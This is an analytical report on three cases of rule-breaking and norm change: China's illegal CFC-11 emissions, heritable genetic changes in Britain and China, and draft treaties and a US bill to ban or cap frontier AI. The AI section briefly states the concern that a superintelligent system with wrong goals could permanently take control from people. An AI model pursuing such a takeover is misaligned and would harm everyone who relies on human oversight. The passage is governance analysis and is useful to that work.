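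*Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that inspectors checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten. They also destroyed two production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas, but the air measurements implied that thousands of tonnes were escaping every year. An industry association insisted that significant use of CFC-11 was impossible because sales of legal blowing agents matched the country's foam output.

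A court case shows that inspectors missed a large amount of CFC-11. Minghe, an insulation company in Zhejiang province, bought 849.5 tonnes of it between August 2017 and June 2019, according to the court record on InforMEA, a United Nations legal database. That is 28 times what inspectors seized nationwide in late 2018, and the company kept buying for almost a year after the inspections began. In April 2020 its legal representative, Qi Erming, became the first person in China to go to prison for polluting the environment with an ozone-depleting gas.

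Qi was sentenced to ten months in prison. China Daily reports that the company paid a fine of 700,000 yuan (about $99,000) and forfeited more than 1.4 million yuan in profits from using the gas. Those profits were about $230 per tonne bought. The firms were damaging the ozone layer for quite small savings, which suggests that moderate fines could deter them if inspectors caught enough of them. ClientEarth's *China's first climate change public interest case could herald new era* describes another Zhejiang case, in which a company that had tried to destroy the evidence had to pay more than 460,000 yuan for ecological damage.

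The New York Times (2021) found that the government cracked down while still denying that there had ever been a serious problem. The government tightened its monitoring of chemical and foam companies and promised a system for tracking the ingredients of CFC-11. Chemical merchants in Shandong told the newspaper that the gas had become scarce and that fewer customers asked for it.

### The fall in emissions

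*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reported that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a single year. By the end of 2019, the concentration was dropping faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres shrank again, and at Mauna Loa CFC-11 stopped rising and falling with the other gases. Lockdowns can't explain these changes, because they happened before the pandemic shut factories.

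Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. The rest of the fall presumably occurred in places that could not be identified from any station's measurements.

Montzka and colleagues attribute the fall in CFC-11 emissions to stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. The timing mostly fits, but production may have started to decline in 2017, before the first study appeared. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and emissions of that chemical from eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11. Publicity probably sped up the end of the trade, but the decline may have already begun.

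The damage to the ozone layer should be small. New foam holds most of its CFC-11 for years, so the factories had probably made far more than had yet escaped into the air. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018 and added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank, the stock of gas made but not yet released. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly what the firms did with the gas. Even at the upper end, the leaks would raise the chlorine in the atmosphere by less than 2.5 per cent.

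### Why China corrected the breach

No government imposed sanctions on China over CFC-11. The treaty's members can suspend a country's right to trade in a controlled substance, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they did not do so until November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading HCFCs.

Milder pressure was enough for China because its government was not pursuing the technology. The factories belonged to private firms that were breaking a national ban, and the gas was worth only a few hundred dollars a tonne to foam makers, too little to justify an international quarrel. Foam makers also had legal alternatives, so the government could enforce the ban without closing the industry. China also had a reason to protect its record under the treaty, which it regularly cites and which includes about half of all the reductions made by developing countries. Local officials may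 have had reasons to ignore the production, but there is no evidence that the central government ordered or wanted it.

The Soviet government answered private protests about its biological weapons with denials and kept the programme going. Chinese officials also issued denials, but closed factories at the same time. Exposure works much better on a state that has little to lose by acting.

### Sources that nobody has placed

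The factories were exposed roughly five years after emissions began to rise, compared with about eighteen years for the Soviet programme. This required no defectors or foreign inspectors in China, because CFC-11 crosses borders and other countries can measure it without permission, as they can the seismic waves from a nuclear test. The method works only when an activity releases a large amount of a distinctive substance, and training an AI model does not.

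It also needs stations in the right places, and large parts of the world still have none nearby. In July 2026 the treaty's Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve regional monitoring and $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports. The fund approved $111 million for projects of all kinds at the same meeting.

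Measurements of some other gases also disagree with what governments report. Countries emit more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than they declare, and the treaty's members were still asking for an explanation in November 2025. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that more of some CFCs than expected is escaping from factories that use them as ingredients for other chemicals. The treaty allows that use, so an unexpected rise in one of those gases does not necessarily mean that anyone is breaking the ban.

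## Heritable genetic changes since 2015: British licences and the gene-edited babies in China

The Chinese factories that made CFC-11 broke a ban that their own government said it supported. Something similar happened in Chinese medicine in 2018, when He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. By then Britain had openly legalised a different kind of inherited genetic change. Neither case is a good example of a state defying a ban, because Britain had not promised to forgo such changes and there is little sign that the Chinese government wanted what He Jiankui did. The cases are comparable because both departed from a widely shared rule, Britain by licensing an exception and He Jiankui by breaking it in secret.

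### What most countries forbid

A heritable genetic change is one that a person can pass on to descendants. Doctors already edit the blood cells of people with sickle-cell disease, but patients don't pass those changes on to their children. A change to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo can end up in every cell of the child, including the child's own eggs or sperm.

The only binding treaty on heritable genetic changes is the Oviedo Convention of 1997. Its article 13 permits changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to introduce "any modification in the genome of any descendants". The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) kept that wording but clarified that it covers research as well as treatment, and that nobody may use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Thirty states had ratified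 the convention by 2023, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023). Britain and Germany never joined, but both prohibit heritable editing in their own laws, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* notes.

In 2020 the philosopher Françoise Baylis and three colleagues surveyed 106 countries, more than half the world's total. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that they found relevant policy documents in 96 of them. *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that 70 countries prohibited heritable editing outright and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions. Those 75 were 78 per cent of the 96, and none of the rest explicitly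 permitted it. Two of the four researchers worked for the Center, which campaigns on the issue, but they published their underlying data. In 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly still knew of no country that explicitly allowed the practice.

The survey counted a guideline without penalties the same as a criminal law. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists four countries that relied on guidelines alone: China, India, Ireland and Japan. China and Japan have since added prison terms. Japan's parliament passed its law on 17 July 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Anyone who implants an edited embryo in a woman or an animal will face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Scientists may still edit embryos for basic research, but they must send the government a plan and wait 60 days before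 starting.

Japan's science and technology agency noted that the country's guidelines already forbade implanting such embryos (JST 2025), so the new law probably changes only the penalty and leaves the count at 75. The law had not taken effect by early November, when the government was collecting comments on matching changes to its research guidelines (日本時事新聞's *ゲノム編集胚の規制法施行に向け、ヒト胚・ES細胞など5指針を改正し1指針を廃止 11月30日まで意見募集* (2026)).

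### How mitochondrial donation works

Britain's exception concerns mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy. They carry 37 genes, separate from the roughly 20,000 in the nucleus, and a child inherits them only from the mother. Faults in these genes can cause blindness or destroy heart muscle. The resulting diseases have no cure. About 1 baby in 5,000 is born with one, according to *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025).

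Many women at risk have a mixture of healthy and faulty mitochondria. Doctors can test their embryos and implant one with few faulty copies. This doesn't work for a woman whose mitochondria are all faulty, and it often fails if most of them are. Mitochondrial donation is meant for these women. The Newcastle Fertility Centre, the only British clinic that has offered it, uses a method called pronuclear transfer:

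1. Doctors collect eggs from the patient and from a donor with healthy mitochondria, and fertilise both, usually with sperm from the patient's partner.
2. Eight to thirteen hours later, each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, small sacs that hold the chromosomes from the egg and the sperm.
3. An embryologist removes the pronuclei from the donor's egg.
4. The embryologist then moves the pronuclei from the patient's egg into the emptied donor egg and fuses them with it.
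5. The embryo grows for five or six days before a doctor transfers it to the patient's womb or freezes it for later.

The procedure resembles the first steps of cloning, but the pronuclei come from a newly fertilised egg, so the child is a genetic mixture of two parents rather than a copy of one. *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases* describes a variant called maternal spindle transfer, in which clinics move the chromosomes from one unfertilised egg to another.

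Either way, the child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor. A girl will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable. Because a boy will not, a committee of the US National Academies recommended in 2016 starting with male embryos, but Britain set no such limit.

### The 2015 vote

British law forbade clinics from implanting an embryo with altered genes, but in 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to allow an exception for mitochondrial disease. Ministers used that power in 2015, after three expert reviews of safety, an ethical inquiry and two public consultations. The House of Commons approved the regulations on 3 February by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords approved them three weeks later by 280 to 48. Britain became the first country to permit mitochondrial donation by law, according to the Nuffield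 Council on Bioethics' *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation* (2015).

Opponents complained that the Commons had only 90 minutes to debate it, but they also had two serious objections (Hansard, 2015). Robert Flello, a Labour member, said that researchers had not finished the safety experiments that the government's own experts had recommended. He also recalled an attempt in China more than a decade earlier, in which a woman conceived triplets and none survived. China's government then outlawed the technique. The health minister, Jane Ellison, replied that the experts had considered the Chinese work and had found nothing to indicate that the British methods were unsafe.

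The other objection was that ministers were wrong to deny that the treatment was genetic modification. Ellison said it was not, because it left the DNA in the nucleus alone and mitochondrial DNA made up just 0.054 per cent of the total. Steve Baker, a Conservative, answered that if a woman's descendants would be free of her disease, someone must have modified the germ line, the cells that carry genes from one generation to the next. Ellison accepted that the change would pass to the next generation. She also conceded that genetic modification had no universally agreed definition and that the government was using a working one. Another member quoted the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which had written that pronuclear transfer "involves genetically modifying a human embryo".

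The critics had the stronger argument, because the government had chosen a definition that made its exception look smaller than it was. It could instead have made a good case by saying that the change was heritable but very small and that the diseases were terrible.

In February 2014, 41 members of the Parliamentary Assembly, eight of them British, signed a declaration that Britain was about to break international law (Dobbin, Agramunt and colleagues (2014), in *Creation of Embryos with Genetic Material from More than Two Progenitor Persons*). They relied on the Oviedo Convention, a UNESCO declaration on the human genome and the European Union's ban on eugenic practices.

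Article 13 does say "any modification", so their objection had some basis in the wording. But Britain was not a party to the convention. The UNESCO text is not binding, and says only that such interventions "could be" contrary to human dignity. Sparing a child a fatal disease is also far from what "eugenics" usually means. In the Lords, opponents raised European law again in a motion to block the regulations, as the UK Parliament's *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation* (2015) records, but they lost heavily. No government is known to have penalised Britain for the decision.

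### Eight children in Newcastle

A British clinic needs a licence to offer mitochondrial donation, and the HFEA must also approve each patient. It approves a patient only if the risk of serious disease is very high and the family could not otherwise have a healthy child genetically related to both parents. By 1 July 2025 it had approved 35 patients, according to HFEA (2025).

Newcastle published its first results that month. They covered 32 of those approvals:

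| Stage reached | Women |
|---|---|
| Approved by the regulator | 32 |
| Eggs collected | 25 |
| Eggs injected with sperm | 22 |
| Pronuclei moved to a donor's egg | 19 |
| Pregnant | 8 |
| Had given birth | 7 |

Eight children were born, four girls and four boys, including one set of twins. Hyslop and colleagues also treated 39 women by testing their embryos, and 18 children were born. An embryo was about half as likely to produce a pregnancy after pronuclear transfer as after testing.

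The treatment lowers the risk of disease but does not remove it, because the embryologist cannot avoid moving a few of the mother's mitochondria along with the pronuclei. Tests found no faulty copies in five of the children. In the other three, faulty copies made up 5, 12 and 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood at birth, below the level at which disease appears. The proportion could in principle rise. Hyslop and colleagues note that the mother's mitochondria took over completely in about a fifth of the stem-cell lines grown from such embryos. They also report that one of six babies born after spindle transfer for infertility had 40 to 60 per cent of its mitochondrial DNA from the mother.

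*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight children were healthy at birth and were developing normally. One later needed treatment for a heart-rhythm disorder and high blood fats, and another had brief seizures that stopped on their own. McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether the procedure contributed to either problem, since ordinary IVF and the mothers' own illnesses also raise some risks. They sampled only blood and urine, and results from these may not match those in the heart or the brain.

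The programme was less open about its results than about its rules. The public learned in 2023 that some babies had been born, but only because The Guardian reported it. The clinic did not disclose the number of babies or their health until 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* criticises the silence. Families' privacy is a reasonable excuse for withholding details, but it hardly explains why other countries considering the treatment had to wait two more years for the basic figures.

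### Mexico first, Australia later

In 2016, before Newcastle had treated anyone, the New York fertility doctor John Zhang helped a Jordanian couple have the first child born after spindle transfer to avoid a mitochondrial disease. He worked through a clinic in Mexico. The United States prohibited the procedure, and Mexico had not yet regulated it (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). In 2017, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique in the United States.

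Zhang had also worked on the failed pregnancy in China that Flello described to the Commons. The American team had turned to Chinese colleagues after the FDA began requiring approval for such work in 2001. Doctors therefore took the same technique out of the United States twice, first to China and then to Mexico. This is good evidence that individual doctors will move abroad to avoid a rule, which was harder to show for gain-of-function research. According to Scientific American, clinics in several other countries without explicit rules have since used mitochondrial donation, mostly to treat infertility.

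In the eleven years since Britain legalised mitochondrial donation, only Australia has followed, in 2022. *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA* reports that the two are still the only countries that regulate pronuclear transfer by law. About 120,000 Australians carry the relevant genetic faults, according to Monash University's *The UK report of the first babies born after mitochondrial donation*, so Australia has more reason than most countries to watch the Newcastle results. Mary Herbert, who helped lead the British research, now also works at Monash.

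### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, set out to make children resistant to HIV. The virus usually enters a cell through a protein called CCR5. A few people inherit two copies of a CCR5 gene that lacks 32 letters of DNA, and they rarely catch HIV. In 2017 He Jiankui began recruiting couples in which the man had the virus and the woman did not.

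His team used CRISPR, a tool in which a short guide molecule finds a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme cuts it. The cell then repairs the cut, usually imperfectly, losing or adding a few letters so that the gene stops working. The team injected CRISPR into each egg at fertilisation and later implanted some of the resulting embryos.

The editing was medically unnecessary. Clinics can wash a man's sperm so that it doesn't transmit HIV, and the team did so. At most, editing could have protected the children from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in much safer ways.

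The edits went badly. Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in the autumn of 2018. According to the data He Jiankui presented, one copy of Lulu's gene had lost 15 letters and the other was unchanged, while one of Nana's copies had lost four letters and the other had gained one. None of these changes matches the natural 32-letter deletion, and nobody had tested whether they would keep HIV out. Lulu's unchanged copy probably leaves her open to infection. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* states that the children turned out not to be immune, but nobody has published a test of their cells.

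There were also signs of mosaicism, in which the cells of one body carry different edits. CRISPR can keep cutting after the fertilised egg has divided, and each cell then repairs its DNA in its own way. Testing a few cells from an embryo cannot establish what the others contain, so the team could not have known exactly what genes it was giving the twins. A third child, from another couple, was born in 2019. He Jiankui has since said that the children are well, but no independent doctor has reported on them.

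The consent process was also poor. The form described the experiment as an AIDS vaccine project, and couples who withdrew after an embryo was implanted were liable for the team's costs. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so these couples had few other ways to have a child and would have found the offer hard to refuse.

### Who knew, and how it came out

Several American scientists knew something of the plan. Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor, told the Associated Press that he had been present when parents gave consent, though his lawyers later denied that he had done research on people. *Human gene editing* cites an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which found that Deem had been more actively involved than people first realised. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of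 a pregnancy in April 2018 and objected in a private email. Researchers at Stanford had also heard of the plan. The university later cleared them of wrongdoing and said they had urged He Jiankui to follow proper procedures.

None of them went public, and it isn't obvious whom they should have told. A chemist who discovers a nerve-gas factory can report it to an international inspectorate, but no comparable body exists for embryo editing. Some of them seem to have believed He Jiankui's claim that he had ethical approval.

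The journalist Antonio Regalado exposed the experiment in MIT Technology Review on 25 November 2018. Regalado had found an entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials that described a plan to edit CCR5 in embryos and implant them. Within hours the Associated Press reported that twins had already been born. He Jiankui had given its reporters access in advance and had prepared YouTube videos, because he meant to announce the births himself. He was due to speak at an international summit on genome editing that was about to open in Hong Kong.

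Regalado therefore brought the news forward by days or weeks, about twenty months after recruitment began. Like Hwang, who faked cloned stem cells in South Korea, He Jiankui had to go public to become famous. A clinic whose paying clients valued their privacy could stay hidden for much longer.

### Whether the Chinese state was complicit

Some people suspected that the Chinese government had known of the experiment or wanted it. He Jiankui worked at a public university and belonged to a government programme that brought talented scientists home. STAT reported in 2019 that his project documents listed state bodies, including the science ministry, among the funders. When the story broke, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article on its website praising the births as a breakthrough, then deleted it.

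Investigators for Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that He Jiankui had organised and paid for the work himself in pursuit of fame and profit. They also found that he had forged an ethical approval and sent other people to take blood tests in place of the men with HIV. The government had a strong interest in clearing itself, and his court trial was closed to the public. Still, someone with official backing would not have needed to forge an approval. He had also been on unpaid leave since February 2018, which would be odd for a state project.

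It is also hard to see what the government stood to gain. The experiment served no military or industrial purpose and embarrassed a country already sensitive about its scientific reputation. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou had edited discarded embryos in the laboratory. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes how Western scientists widely called Chinese rules too lenient at the time.

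The evidence for negligence is much stronger than the evidence for complicity. A 2003 guideline forbade this kind of experiment but set no specific punishment. Zou and colleagues report that several agencies shared supervision, with none in the lead, and that members of hospital ethics committees often had no relevant training. Some people call the case "ethical dumping", which means taking experiments that strict countries would reject to places with laxer rules. The label describes the position of the Americans who advised He Jiankui, but not his own, since he was working in China.

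### Prison, new laws and a refusal in Moscow

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because editing an embryo was not itself a crime in China.

A year later, China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, under an amended article 336 of the Criminal Law. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison and especially serious ones up to seven. The earlier conviction rested on the older offence, although BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls the amendment retrospective legislation to justify the jailing. China also added an article on embryo research to its Civil Code, and in 2024 a national ethics committee declared that any clinical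 research on heritable editing was irresponsible and not allowed.

Russia dealt with a similar proposal in 2019, before anyone was pregnant. Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, said he wanted to edit CCR5 in the embryos of women with HIV who responded poorly to drugs. This was a better medical reason than He Jiankui's, since a mother can infect her child during pregnancy or birth. Rebrikov then turned to deaf couples whose children would all be deaf because both parents carried the same genetic fault. Rebrikov asked for permission, and the health ministry said it was too early. Zou and colleagues confirm that he has not gone ahead.

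WHO set up an 18-member advisory committee in December 2018. While the committee was working, WHO's director-general asked national regulators not to allow any further attempts. The committee's 2021 report recommended standards for governments and covered medical travel and illegal, unethical and unsafe research, according to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*. The report also proposed a confidential way to report suspicious experiments, which might have helped the scientists who knew about the twins. WHO can only advise, so none of this binds governments or clinics.

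### What each route did to the norm

He Jiankui's secret experiment led China and Japan to replace guidelines with laws that carry prison sentences. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025) traces Japan's decision to a government report that followed the births in China. Nobody has shown that any country relaxed its law because of the experiment.

Scientific bodies, by contrast, became more open to eventual trials. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit said that embryo editing was still too risky to try in patients, but that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The scandal did not stop this softening, which had begun before the twins were born. The US National Academies had accepted in a 2017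 report that trials might one day be justified for serious diseases.

Britain's open route seems to have changed the norm, within narrow limits. In 2014, 41 members of the Parliamentary Assembly said that Britain's plan violated international law. In 2023, the Assembly called for a total ban on heritable editing that would last even if the technique became safe, but it referred each time to editing nuclear DNA, which leaves out mitochondrial donation. Article 13 has not changed, and Bernardo Álvarez (2026) argues in *Human germline genome editing* that its wording leaves room for certain interventions.

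British law still forbids implanting an embryo with edited nuclear genes, although *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* predicts that the mitochondrial law is likely to lead to legal editing of the nucleus.

Britain probably had more influence than He Jiankui because it gave other governments a model to copy, with criteria, a regulator and eventually results, while he gave them an example to avoid. But the two cases also differed in what was done, not just in how openly. Replacing 37 genes to prevent a deadly disease is easier to accept than disabling a healthy gene for no good reason, and it might have won more support even if a doctor had first done it in secret. Zhang's work in Mexico partly tests this idea. It was medically justified but also irregular, and it led to a warning letter and no prison sentence.

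### Base editing in 2026

CRISPR's main weakness in embryos is that it cuts through both strands of the DNA. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University found that human embryos often fail to repair this cut and can lose part or all of a chromosome as a result. Base editing, a newer method, avoids cutting both strands. It uses a modified enzyme to find the chosen place in the DNA and change one chemical letter into another. This is often enough, because many inherited diseases come from a single wrong letter. In 2025 doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder.

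Researchers have now tried the method in human embryos. Their results may make it possible to engineer embryos, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* reports that Kathy Niakan's laboratory at the University of Cambridge is also working on base editing.

Base editing has its own risks. The enzyme can change nearby letters of the same kind, or similar stretches of DNA elsewhere. It can also act after the embryo has begun to divide, which again produces mosaicism. These errors are harder to detect in an embryo, which can spare only a handful of cells for testing, than in a blood treatment, where a doctor can sample thousands of edited cells before returning the rest to the patient.

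One argument for going ahead, raised in KSL, is that patients whose own disease has been treated by gene editing can still pass the faulty gene to their children. The usual reply is that doctors can test most such couples' embryos and implant a healthy one, as they already do for many inherited diseases. Editing would be the only way to have a genetically related child without the disease when every embryo is bound to have it, for example when both parents have the same recessive disorder. Such couples are rare, so a company would struggle to make a business out of them alone and might be tempted to offer editing more widely.

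### Companies looking for a permissive country

In the summer of 2025 Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, became the first person to announce a company, Manhattan Project, for making gene-edited babies. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". Tie had briefly been married to He Jiankui, who had left prison and was vowing to resume his work, but she said that he had nothing to do with the company (Stein (2025)). Greely, the Stanford law professor, warned in the same broadcast that in reproduction "the things you are breaking are babies".

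Tie now runs another company, Origin Genomics in New York. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company is testing its methods on cells and hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Preventive, a Californian start-up founded by Lucas Harrington, has similar aims. KQED, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a handful of such firms in the San Francisco Bay Area. OPB (2026) reports that some people in the field are also talking about making children taller or more intelligent. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence those traits, however, and nobody knows how to edit that many safely.

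American law stands in their way. Since late 2015 Congress has attached a condition to the FDA's budget that stops the agency from considering any trial in which a pregnancy would begin with a deliberately altered embryo. Companies have looked at several ways round it:

- Preventive has been seeking locations abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be more flexible, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*. The company says that it is doing only preclinical research.
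- Tie has pointed to "Right to Try" laws in several US states, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) reports. These generally let very ill patients take drugs that have passed an early safety trial but lack full approval. No embryo-editing treatment has passed any trial, so it is hard to see how one would qualify.

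South Africa might also look attractive. Zou and colleagues describe its 2024 research guidelines as more encouraging of heritable editing than other countries' guidelines. No company is known to have tried to work there.

These companies talk about openness as the British did, but none of them is overseen by a regulator that could approve each patient and withdraw a licence. If Preventive started pregnancies in the Emirates, the government there would be the one permitting what most others ban, perhaps without much thought. Other states would have few options. They could prosecute their own citizens for taking part, if their laws reach that far, but they could hardly refuse entry to the resulting children.

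Critics want a pause or a permanent ban. Jamie Metzl, who served on WHO's advisory committee, told NewsNation that attempting embryo editing now would amount to "Nuremberg style human experimentation". In 2019 scientists including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier called for a moratorium. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other professional and industry groups asked for a ten-year moratorium. Their members develop treatments for existing patients and could lose public trust after another scandal, so they have commercial as well as ethical reasons for caution.

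A ten-year moratorium is a weaker demand than the Parliamentary Assembly's, because it leaves open the possibility that editing will become acceptable once it is safe. It would also bind nobody unless governments adopted it. The American restriction is temporary, since Congress has to renew it with each budget. If it lapsed, the FDA could consider applications again, but applicants would still have to persuade the agency that a trial was safe enough to begin.

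## Proposals to ban or cap frontier AI, and who could carry on alone

No international agreement bans or limits frontier AI. So far there are only draft treaties, a bill in the US Congress and a good deal of campaigning, but the drafts are detailed enough to show what a ban would forbid and which governments would be able to ignore it.

### Why some people want a ban and others don't

Campaigners mainly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers train AI models instead of programming them line by line, so nobody can directly set a model's goals or be sure how it will act in a new situation. Campaigners fear that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could permanently take control from people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed draft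 treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long warned that such AI could kill everyone. The paper cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at everything.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers such rules premature. He argues that limits on research would entrench a few large companies. He has also compared regulating superhuman AI to regulating near-supersonic passenger flights in 1925, before anyone could build the aircraft. That comparison has become less convincing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, describes AI that builds its own successors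 without human help as not yet possible but perhaps near.

The objection that a ban would do harm is stronger, and supporters concede much of it. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think racing ahead is worse.

### The most detailed draft

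Scher and colleagues' draft would put the United States and China in charge. The two would form an executive council, and either could veto its decisions. The agreement limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs:

- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden.
- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
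- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods.
- Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.

The technical body that runs the agreement could make exceptions, for example for medical AI or self-driving cars.

The cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as much compute as the cap allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The draft would let people keep using these models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

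Chips are the easiest part to control. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Members would have 120 days to register their existing clusters, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. This is feasible because the industry is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

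The rules on research are more intrusive. They forbid work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Without such rules, the compute limits would soon become ineffective, because better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission.

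Members would normally deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with non-members to encourage them to join. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how they used it. The draft allows members to use force as a last resort.

The draft is already out of date in one respect. It controls training much more tightly than use, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If models can now do a growing part of AI research, people could still use them to develop better methods after a halt to training, unless inspectors also monitored how the models were used. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that controls on use would then need to be more invasive.

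### Miotti's treaty and the bill in Congress

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, drafted a simpler treaty with Akash Wasil in 2023. It also centres on a worldwide compute cap, but leaves members to negotiate the agency that would enforce it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

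In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, amid calls from industry and government for a pause, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress has not passed it. The bill would set prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place.

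The bill defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Prosecutors could argue that some models already on sale meet that definition. Scher and colleagues define it much more narrowly, as only AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but their compute cap would stop most developers long before they built such a system.

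The bill would bind only people and companies under American law, though it would make international agreements a goal of US policy. If Congress passed it and no other country followed, the United States would be holding back alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

### How a state could leave

Most arms treaties have a withdrawal clause like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares these clauses and asks what an AI agreement should contain.

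| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year | United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan |
| Scher and colleagues' AI draft | 1 year, and removal of AI chips | – |
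| Finke's AI proposal | 4 months | – |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast a state can build a data centre. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, might get enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and start building a data centre to house them. A member that wants to stay ahead must be free to resume before that data centre is ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a longer notice period could leave the member bound while the outsider caught up. Four months is short but not unusual, as about 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required no more notice than that.

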